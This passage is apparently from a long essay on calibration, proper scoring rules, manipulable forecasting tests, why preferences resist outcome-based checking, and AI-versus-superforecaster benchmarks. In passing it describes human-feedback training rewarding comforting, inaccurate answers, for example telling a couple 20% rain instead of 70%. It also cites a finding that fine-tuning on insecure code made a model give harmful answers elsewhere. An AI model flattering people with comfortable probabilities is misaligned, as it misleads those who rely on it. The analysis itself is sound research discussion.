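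If the outcomes are independent, the expected square in a bin has two parts. The first is the squared gap between the total of the forecasts and the total of the true probabilities, which is zero when the forecaster is honest. The second comes from chance and equals the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the events in the bin, where $p$ is each event's true probability. Every event is in one of the two bins, so the chance parts add up to the same amount whatever the forecaster reports, and honest reporting minimizes the expected total. Standard binned measures divide by the size of each bin first, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of chance by grouping more forecasts together.

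The new measure still gives little credit for discrimination. On the 100 events above, both A and B would score 0. On 100 fresh events of the same kind, A's expected score would be 0.0021 and B's 0.0012, which are their Brier scores divided by 100. Honest reporting has an advantage, but it shrinks as the record grows.

Gokul and colleagues proved that when outcomes arrive one at a time, a complete and sound calibration measure must sometimes favor a lie. Their simplest illustration assumes that the order of the forecasts doesn't matter. Ten fair coin tosses are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. About once in a thousand times, all ten tosses land tails. An honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 50% with no successes, which looks badly calibrated. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the ten certain events ends with ten successes out of twenty, which looks perfectly calibrated.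 Lying only in this rare case therefore gives a better average result than always being honest.

Gokul and colleagues reduce the incentive to lie, though, by subtracting from a calibration measure the error that luck alone would explain, then adding a small multiple of the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. The possible gain from lying then becomes almost exponentially small in the number of forecasts.

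Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, wanted a low error to guarantee that people who act on the forecasts do nearly as well as if they had always heard the overall frequency. They found that no complete measure can guarantee this and also be close to truthful in every case, because decisions change at thresholds, so a tiny difference in a forecast can matter a great deal. Adding a little random noise to the true probabilities removes most of this conflict.

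### Passing the test without knowing anything

All of this concerns forecasters who know the true probabilities. A worse problem is that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing them.

Dawid proved that a forecaster who uses the true probabilities will pass the calibration test in the long run, so failing a long enough test is good evidence against a forecaster. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that passing is not good evidence in a forecaster's favor. They found a procedure that makes a forecaster calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days, using only the record of past days and past forecasts. Hart, who found a short proof of the result, recalls that several journals rejected the paper without review because the claim "cannot be true".

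The procedure has to pick some of its forecasts at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controls the weather and can work out the next forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry whenever it is 50% or higher. Every forecast would then miss by at least 50 points. Random forecasts defeat this strategy, provided the opponent has to settle the weather before the forecast is drawn.

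Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets out the proof as a game between a forecaster and this "rainmaker". It goes in three steps.

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any dice the rainmaker rolls. Each day the forecaster could work out the chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%.
2. That would make the forecaster calibrated, or nearly so. The forecaster says 70% only when the true chance is between 65% and 75%. Over many such days, luck moves the frequency by perhaps another five points, so it ends up between 60% and 80%.
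3. The forecaster doesn't know the strategy. But the game has a fixed number of days and a fixed list of possible forecasts, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. It states that, in a finite game where players may randomize, if one player has a good reply to every strategy of the other, then that player also has a single strategy that is good against all of them.

The third step is surprising because it swaps "for every" and "there is", which is not generally valid in ordinary logic. Hart observes that every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. The swap is valid here because of randomization.

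Hart's version also shows that a forecaster can achieve an expected calibration error of at most $1/N$ within $N^3$ days. That is 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points, and 8,000 days, or about 22 years, for five. The proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing it, but others have since written explicit ones. The strategy works against a hostile rainmaker, so it also works against ordinary weather.

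A stricter test checks calibration separately on different sets of days. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall but fails when odd and even days are checked separately. If the weather repeats a pattern of two wet days and then two dry ones, the same forecaster passes that check, and we need another. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra considered every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, one forecasting scheme can still pass them all on any sequence.

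Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a set number of days and passes someone who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Someone who knows nothing can also pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever the weather does. The proof uses the same kind of game. The result is easier to understand for a test that must decide after one day. Almost any forecast might have been correct, so a test that rarely fails a true expert has to pass almost everybody.

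Sandroni and Wojciech Olszewski later looked for the limits of this result. Ignorant forecasters can also pass tests that don't have to pass anyone by a set date, as long as the tests use only the forecasts actually made and fail people in finite time. According to *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass must examine the forecaster's whole theory, including predictions contingent on data that nobody has yet seen when the test rejects the forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). A weather office that only announces tomorrow's chance of rain could not take it, and such tests may need an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

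The tester can also screen out ignorant forecasters by making further assumptions. One is that the true process belongs to some limited class, so the tester can fail anyone whose forecasts don't fit it. Another is that forecasters have limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently. The theorems show that a cheating strategy exists, but not that anyone could run it against every test.

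A proper scoring rule does not solve the problem by itself. Foster and Vohra considered passing a forecaster whose average logarithmic score is the best possible given how unpredictable the weather is, but the tester would have to know that unpredictability beforehand. For example, an average Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone could expect if each of the 100 events really had a 30% chance, but it would be a poor score if B's probabilities were the true ones.

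### Comparing two forecasters

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert to any desired degree of precision within a fixed time, even if the tester has no prior knowledge of the process being forecast.

The test multiplies the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened, and ranks the expert with the larger product higher. This amounts to comparing their total logarithmic scores. On the 100 events above, B's product is about a billion times A's, although the calibration test cannot distinguish them.

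Comparison with a rival can show that a forecaster lacks information when a test of that forecaster alone would not. Suppose that each evening a coin toss decides whether tomorrow's chance of rain will be 90% or 10%. Someone who can't see the coin and always says 50% is giving a correct probability for what they know, so a test that rarely fails true experts will rarely fail them. But they will soon do much worse than a forecaster who sees the coin.

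Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, state the result as follows: either the test picks the informed expert, or the two experts' forecasts are close. They also show that when the forecasts are close, the test can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert gives a 99% chance of rain on the first day, the other gives 100%, and they agree on every day after that. If the first expert is right, there is still a 99% chance that it will rain and the test will prefer the second. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's own test names a winner only if one expert's product becomes infinitely larger than the other's in the long run, and otherwise gives no result. It almost never picks the wrong expert when one of them is right, but it needs an infinite sequence of forecasts.

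Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, apply calibration to pairs of forecasts. In the months when one economist gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%, unemployment cannot have risen both 40% and 30% of the time. If they disagree like this often enough, at least one of them must fail the calibration test. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run. A forecaster who doesn't know them, tested alongside an expert who does, fails for all but a small set of possible processes, in a technical sense of "small".

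Most of these guarantees require at least one of the forecasters being compared to know the truth, and real forecasters seldom do. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of them does, several ignorant experts can each pass a test designed to identify those who know. A comparison then establishes only which record is better. A forecaster can also game the comparison more easily if they know exactly how their rival makes forecasts, because the rival's method and the scoring formula together form another known test.

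### Calibration as a target

Calibration is still useful. Qiao and Zhao note that people who act on perfectly calibrated forecasts never do worse over the whole record than if they had heard only the overall frequency. Miscalibrated forecasts don't guarantee this. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 35% would carry one on all 100 days if they trusted C, but on only 20 if they trusted B. Someone with a 50% threshold would act the same way under both, so C's underconfidence hurts only some users.

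However, the guarantee covers only matching the overall frequency, which A already does. A developer who rewarded an AI system for calibration alone would have no reason to prefer B to A, and if the reward were ECE, sampling luck would push B's forecasts towards A's. It makes more sense to reward a proper score, which also counts discrimination, and to use calibration to diagnose a forecaster that scores poorly.

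The theorems about ignorant forecasters also limit the scoring argument. Outcomes can show that one system forecast better than another on the same questions, but showing that either system's probabilities were right requires assumptions about how predictable the events were.

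## The argument that forecasts can be checked and preferences cannot

The scoring argument has four premises:

1. A well-posed factual question gets an outcome that does not depend on anyone's approval.
2. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster's best report is the probability they actually hold.
3. Over many questions, the score ranks forecasters by the quality of their probabilities.
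4. Nothing plays the outcome's part for a preference or a value.

The conclusion is that developers can specify and check how well an AI system forms beliefs, but have no comparable way to specify and check whether it has the right preferences.

Premise 1 fits questions about tomorrow's rain, though many factual questions resolve late or never. Premises 2 and 3 rest on the theory of proper scoring rules and share its limits. Without premise 4, the argument would show that forecasts can be checked but leave open whether preferences can be too.

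### Training on evidence instead of approval

Developers often train AI assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then favours answers with high predicted approval. Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding ask the assistant about rain, and the evidence supports a 70% chance. They might prefer to hear 20%. If enough people rate comforting answers highly, training will reward comfort. Under the Brier score, an answer of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.46, against 0.21 for 70%, whatever the couple prefer.

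Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that learns from evidence instead of approval. Its central component, the Predictor, gives probabilities for statements that are either true or false. Training aims at the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the set of probabilities you get by starting with a broad initial set, called the prior, and revising it by the rules of probability in the light of a fixed body of data. If $P$ is the posterior and $Q$ is the Predictor's set of probabilities, the training objective $J$ has to satisfy

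$$J(P) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P.$$

This closely resembles strict propriety, with the posterior in place of the forecaster's belief. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data and not on any preference about their effects, so they also bar feedback about consequences from its training. An honest answer can still be wrong if there is little data. Computing the posterior exactly is usually infeasible, so people usually can't check an answer against it as they would check a rain forecast against a rain gauge.

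Most training data consist of things people have said, many of them false. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label each item either as a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as a *communication act*, which is a particular source saying something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. It is true that the society said this, but the Predictor has to estimate separately how probable the claim is. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if someone flooded the internet with the words "the Earth is flat" in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the same design. The system would learn more about the people who say this, but would not necessarily treat the claim as true.

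The argument that the Predictor will be accurate builds on these labels. For each claim somebody makes, training includes a hidden yes/no variable for whether it is true. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of chemists wrote about it, so Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to do better by working out the facts than by imitating each writer. With enough computation, its probabilities should approach the posterior, and it should very rarely assign near-certainty to something when the posterior does not. They treat its ability to infer facts from many reports as an assumption that developers would have to test on a real system.

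Some sentences do not make claims about the world. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, and "Red is the best color" expresses a taste, though it looks like a description. The system would record only that somebody said them. Bengio and colleagues treat "torture is wrong" the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether that sentence can be true, but everyone accepts that it can be true that a particular person said it. This neutrality limits the accuracy guarantee to claims with a determinate truth value. Even if moral claims have one, Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the system will converge on the moral truth.

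This argument is better than dismissing values as mere opinion because it doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. It requires only the weaker claim that there is no agreed way to determine which moral claims are true.

Bengio and colleagues also leave a value judgement to people when they use the Predictor as a safety check. The Predictor estimates how much an output would raise the probability of some harmful event, and the surrounding software withholds the output if the increase is too large. The designers define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues call choosing it correctly "an important and very difficult normative question" and don't try to answer it. They add that a definition good enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

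### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The idea of separating the two kinds of judgement predates this design. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government in which citizens would vote on values but bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare that officials could calculate after the fact. The measure might start from GDP and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators would bet on it, and a proposal would become law when their bets clearly implied that it would raise expected welfare.

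Suppose a town has to choose between a stadium and a flood wall, and its council measures welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. Traders could buy a contract that pays \$1 for each point of the town's welfare score in ten years if the town builds the wall, and refunds them if it doesn't. Another contract would do the same for the stadium. If the wall contract trades at \$64 and the stadium contract at \$58, the town builds the wall.

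The market gives traders a reason to use what they know, because anyone who thinks a price is wrong can expect to profit by correcting it. Hanson reports that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a way of aggregating both values and information, and said he wanted to replace only the part that aggregates information.

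No bet can settle whether the council chose the right measure. If the measure left out leisure, traders could forecast the score perfectly and every contract would pay out correctly, even while the townspeople worked themselves to exhaustion. Hanson accepts that the results depend on what voters ask for, and says those results could range from extreme socialism to a minimal state.

### Why behavior doesn't settle what people want

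Voting is a crude way to find out what people value, so we might look for a more objective one. Fornasiere and colleagues describe human values as "notoriously difficult to specify, subject to revision, and far from universally shared". But preferences affect what people do, so perhaps their behavior could serve as the outcomes against which claims about preferences are checked. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to work out what a person wants by watching their choices. This is difficult because people's choices depend both on what they want and on how well they pursue it.

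Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two functions. A *reward function* $R$ gives the value to that person of each action in each situation. A *planner* $p$ turns the reward function into behavior, including all the person's mistakes. The behavior $\pi$ is then

$$\pi = p(R).$$

For any behavior $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

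A woman who takes an umbrella on every cloudy morning may want to stay dry and choose sensibly, want to get wet and choose as badly as possible, or not care and take it out of habit. All three explanations fit everything she does. Watching her for longer won't show which is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

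Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner lengthens the program only slightly, because it adds little more than two minus signs. The habit explanation is among the simplest, since it needs little beyond a description of the behavior, while a realistic account of human biases is long. These results hold only if the programming language is reasonable, because a contrived one could make any explanation short.

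The three explanations of the umbrella give the same probability to every choice the woman makes, so they get the same score under every scoring rule. When two people disagree about the chance of rain, a long enough record usually shows who forecasts better. But a system could predict the woman's choices perfectly and still, when asked to help her get what she wants, arrange for her to get wet.

Nobody seriously believes that she wants to get wet. Armstrong and Mindermann say that we rule this out by making *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation alone cannot supply these. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so we must share many such assumptions. Shared assumptions may be good enough for building useful systems, but they are a form of agreement, and the rain gauge was appealing because it requires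 no further agreement once people have settled the criteria.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. A common starting assumption is that people choose rationally given their beliefs, apart from random influences that the researcher can't see. Even then, behavior alone doesn't determine both preferences and beliefs. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view, or may wrongly believe that the road is faster. Researchers who know one can sometimes infer the other. In Rawat and Rust's example, researchers can infer professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve because it is reasonable to assume that the players want to win the game.

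Experiments can help too. If we convince the commuter that the inland road is faster and they still take the coast road, speed was probably not the reason. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when this kind of intervention is necessary. Suppose a diner remembers every good meal as good, but also remembers half the bad ones as good. A restaurant that is good 40% of the time will seem good 70% of the time:

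$$0.4 + 0.5\times 0.6 = 0.7.$$

If the diner learns from these memories in the ordinary way, they will choose restaurants exactly as an unbiased diner would in a town where that restaurant really is good 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which diner is biased.

Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad experiences more heavily the surer they already are. An observer can detect this by arranging a long enough run of failures, because a biased person keeps choosing the failing option after an unbiased one would have given up. The observer can't use the same test to detect a fixed tendency to remember some good meals as bad.

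We could avoid some of this guesswork by asking people what they want, but their answers depend on how and where we ask. People tend to be willing to pay more for a soft drink at a luxury resort than at a beach bar. That alone is no objection, because a question can specify the place, just as a rain forecast does. It is a harder problem when an answer changes with the wording alone. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate, but refuses it when the surgeon mentions a 10% death rate. If a forecaster gave two different probabilities for the same event, one would score better once the outcome was known, but no later event shows which of the patient's answers was the real preference.

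### Scoring predictions of choices

So far the evidence supports premise 4, but as it stands the premise is too strong. Developers already train models of human preference by scoring them against outcomes. The usual model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out, is called Bradley-Terry. It gives each answer a rating $r$, and the chance that a person chooses answer A over answer B is a logistic function of the difference in ratings:

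$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal ratings give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-rated option a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The training penalty for each comparison is the logarithmic score of the actual choice, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people make each choice. The outcome records somebody's approval, but whether they approved is a fact that doesn't depend on what the developer hoped for.

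Economists fit the same kind of formula to real decisions by maximum likelihood, which uses the same score. The largest published application of this method that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Scores can also expose a bad model of preferences. Suppose Ann ranks three films A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cat ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of ratings can reproduce this pattern, since A would have to be above B, B above C, and C above A. A Bradley-Terry model does best by rating the films equally and predicting 50% for each pair, for an average logarithmic score of 0.693. Giving each pair its own probability allows a prediction of 67% and improves the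 score to 0.637. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model.

Premise 2 also has a counterpart for preferences. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a payment scheme that makes it optimal to state what something is worth to you. In one common version, you bid for an umbrella and a random number then sets the price. If the price is below your bid, you buy the umbrella at that price. If it is above your bid, there is no sale.

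Suppose the umbrella is worth \$10 to you and the price is equally likely to be anything from \$0 to \$20. Bidding \$14 instead of \$10 matters only if the price falls between \$10 and \$14, and then you pay more than the umbrella is worth to you. Bidding \$6 matters only if the price falls between \$6 and \$10, and then you miss a bargain. Each of these mistakes costs you an average of 40 cents. If the umbrella is worth $v$ dollars to you and you bid $b$, your expected loss is

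$$\frac{(b-v)^2}{40}.$$

Apart from the scale, this is the expected loss from misreporting a probability under the Brier score.

However, the scheme cannot show that a valuation is mistaken. Rainfall records could show that the man in the desert town was wrong, even if he reported his beliefs honestly. But suppose someone honestly bids \$10 for a useless gadget and buys it for \$8. The scheme has worked as intended. The buyer may regret the purchase next week, but that regret is another preference, held at another time, and someone has to decide which of the two counts. Outcomes can reveal a mistake if the purchase depended on a belief. For example, if the buyer thought the gadget would keep the rain off, using it in the rain can prove them wrong.

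### A 60/40 split

Suppose 100 people compare two answers from an assistant, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. A perfect predictor who knows nothing about the individuals gives a 60% chance that the next person like them will choose A. The expected logarithmic score is 0.673, against 0.984 for someone who says 90%. In a Bradley-Terry model, A's rating should be 0.41 higher than B's. The developer can check all of this, but still has to decide what the assistant should do:

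- It could always give A, which suits 60 people.
- It could give A at random 60% of the time, which suits 52 people on average.
- It could give each person the answer they prefer, if it can tell the two groups apart and if telling people different things does no harm.
- It could always give B. This suits only 40 people, but it might be right if A contains a joke that the 60 find mildly funny and the 40 find deeply insulting.

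The forecast of 60% is equally good in all four cases.

The same number can also result from different sets of preferences. It may be that 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, in the model, the randomness in people's choices comes from individual biases that follow one particular bell-shaped curve. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying how preferences are distributed among different types of people requires rankings of three or more answers, not just choices between pairs.

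Developers often remove the disagreement before training. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes it as standard to collect labels from several people and keep the majority's choice. If 60% of a large population prefers A to B, a majority of five people drawn at random will choose A 68% of the time. With 101 people, this rises to about 98%. A model trained on these labels can correctly report 68% or 98%, because it is now predicting what a majority of the group will choose.

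Training on individual choices doesn't avoid the problem of weighing people against each other either. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and the 60 people rank the answers A, B, C while the 40 rank them B, C, A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when standard preference learning ignores differences between people, it ranks the answers by *Borda count*, which here is the number of times each answer wins if all 100 people compare every pair.

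| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

B ranks first, although 60% of people prefer A to both alternatives. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons predicts that only 42% of people will choose A over B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Borda count favors compromise answers, which no group strongly objects to, over answers that a narrower majority supports. Later training makes the assistant more likely to give the compromise answer.

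The developer can correct the faulty prediction by giving each pair its own probability, which will improve the logarithmic score. But even with perfect predictions of 60%, 60% and 100%, majority rule still selects A and the Borda count still selects B. Both are reasonable ways to combine people's rankings, and the score provides no basis for choosing between them.

Asking how strongly people feel doesn't settle it either. In the essay *value learning in the absence of ground truth*, Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Alice says it would give her 1 unit of happiness, and Bob says 3.5. Alice may still enjoy it more, because her unit may be larger. Even if they shared a unit, it would still be unclear how to trade total happiness against fairness. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* traces several impossibility theorems in ethics to objectives like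 these, which people want to pursue together but cannot reduce to one another.

### What remains of the contrast

An agreed voting rule could serve as the outcome. Once people have settled on majority rule, anyone can check whether the assistant gave the majority's answer. Weather forecasters also had to choose a threshold of 0.01 inches before anyone could score their forecasts, so both kinds of check depend on human choices.

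The difference between forecasts and preferences appears when people disagree about the criteria. If one office wants to count rain from 0.01 inches and another from a centimeter, they can ask two separate questions and settle both with the same gauge, so neither has to give way. If one group wants the majority's answer and another wants the compromise, a forecaster can predict what each rule would select, but if everyone has to receive the same answer, one group will not get its way.

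Some people have tried to find checkable outcomes for moral questions. Econlib's *individual truths democratic truths expert truths and market truths* proposes finding out whether eating meat is immoral by betting on whether the United States will have banned meat from live animals by 2100. Forecasters could be scored on that question, though only after a long wait. But legislators might ban meat because of a disease or because a substitute has become cheaper. Even if they ban it for moral reasons, the result is evidence about morality only if people in 2100 will judge such things better than we do. The essayist, who sees no difference between scientific truth and moral opinion, may be happy to assume they will, but no outcome in 2100 will show whether that assumption was correct.

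Premise 4 should therefore be narrower. Outcomes can show what people choose, and often what happens when they get it, but they cannot by themselves show whether the choice was good or how much one person's wishes should count against another's. Both questions may still have right answers.

### Requests that mix facts and values

People rarely ask an assistant for a probability alone. A patient who asks "Is this drug safe?" wants to know both how likely the side effects are and whether the risk is acceptable. When someone rates the reply for helpfulness, the rating combines whether it was true, considerate and clear. One objection to the scoring argument is therefore that the epistemic and moral parts of an assistant's work may be too entangled to check one without the other. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar objection to Hanson's scheme, saying he doubted that values and beliefs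 could be separated so easily.

There is some evidence that training links them too. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Even scientific work involves values. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, point out that whether scientists should worry more about false positives or false negatives depends on their values and resources. They also argue that science aims at understanding and not just prediction. The AI system AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but does not explain why they fold as they do. Thais and colleagues recommend calibration as an explicit target for scientific AI, alongside traceable reasoning, coherence, verifiability and intelligibility. A proper score covers calibration but does not measure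 whether a scientist could follow the reasoning. The scoring argument's conclusion about epistemic performance therefore holds for forecasting, which is only part of epistemic performance.

The best reply to the objection is that developers only need to identify a factual part of each request, without dividing the whole request into facts and values. "Is this drug safe?" contains the question "What is the chance of serious bleeding within 30 days?" Two doctors who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still agree on how to score the answer. The same reply covers false positives and false negatives, because regulators who would act at different levels of risk can use the same forecast, just as people who would carry an umbrella at different chances of rain can. Bengio and colleagues rely on this separation by letting people define the harmful event and having the Predictor estimate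 its probability. They also train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from a language model that has learned to imitate people.

This reply applies to the forecasts, but not to everything the assistant does with them. Someone still has to decide which questions are worth answering. An assistant could give perfectly calibrated probabilities for every side effect of a drug and never mention that the drug halves the risk of a stroke. Patients who relied on it would make worse decisions, but its score would not fall.

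## What scores show about human and AI forecasters

Premise 3 of the scoring argument is that, over many questions, the score ranks forecasters by the quality of their probabilities. The best public record for testing this comes from ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval. Both score people's and AI systems' forecasts of future events as the questions resolve.

### How the two benchmarks work

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with members of the public and with *superforecasters*, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. The organizers release new questions every two weeks and give AI teams 24 hours to answer. Each round now has 500 questions, and *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the two kinds. A program generates the *dataset questions* from public data.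 One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual during a 30-day period in late 2025. The *market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

The organizers average each forecaster's Brier scores separately for the two kinds of question, then weight the two averages equally. In the original design, they scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, so until a question resolved, a forecaster scored best by agreeing with the crowd.

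Superforecasters answered 200 of the questions in July 2024. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median of their forecasts.

Metaculus recruits people more often for FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

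Metaculus compares the teams by a *head-to-head score*, which is based on the difference between their logarithmic scores. For a yes/no question it is

$$100\,(\ln p_{\text{bots}} - \ln p_{\text{Pros}}),$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what happened. If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 70%, the bots score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't.

### From a clear human lead to a near tie

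Superforecasters clearly beat the best model in the first ForecastBench results. In October 2025 they still led, with an average Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. Early in 2026, the organizers moved that projection to March or May 2027, depending on the scale they used.

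Both projected dates turned out to be too late, though July 2026 fell within their 95% intervals. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

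Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute that runs ForecastBench considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

FutureEval shows a similar change. The latest result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
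|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6, as the p-value implies |

On yes/no questions, a lead of 20 points is like assigning 61% instead of 50% to the outcome that occurred, and a lead of 0.26 points is like assigning 50.13% instead of 50%. The p-value for the summer result was 0.935, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than this.

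Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots catch up. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A ranking therefore depends partly on whether it counts a single bot or a team of bots as the forecaster.

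de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that he changed his mind after writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, but de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The two benchmarks support "equal" better than "beat".

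### How many questions it takes

Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable because they are equally good or because they answered too few questions. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.01 better than another's. This gap is meaningful, because being ten percentage points off on every question worsens a forecaster's expected score by the same amount. But scores on a single question can differ by much more. If one forecaster says 70% and the other 80%, their scores differ by 0.05 if the event happens and by 0.15 if it doesn't.

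Now suppose that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question. With $n$ independent questions, the 95% interval for their average difference extends $1.96\times 0.15/\sqrt{n}$ on each side of the observed value. If the observed gap equals the true one, the interval excludes zero when

$$n > \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.15}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 860.$$

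Even with 860 questions, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time if the true gap were 0.01, because the observed gap is as likely to be smaller than that as larger. Raising the chance to 80% requires about 1,770 questions. A gap twice as large needs only a quarter as many, which is why 93 questions were enough to establish the Pros' lead in the second quarter of 2025.

The same calculation shows that the current contest would be hard to settle. The spring interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points, a typical interval would exclude zero only after roughly 800 shared questions. At about 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take nearly three years, and the bots would have changed long before then.

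Counting forecasts can also exaggerate the evidence. In an independent analysis of ForecastBench in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reports that by August 2026 the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts. But the 521 forecasts come from only about 110 questions, each asked for several dates. They are not independent tests, because a share price that is unusually high after 90 days will often still be high after 180.

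### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

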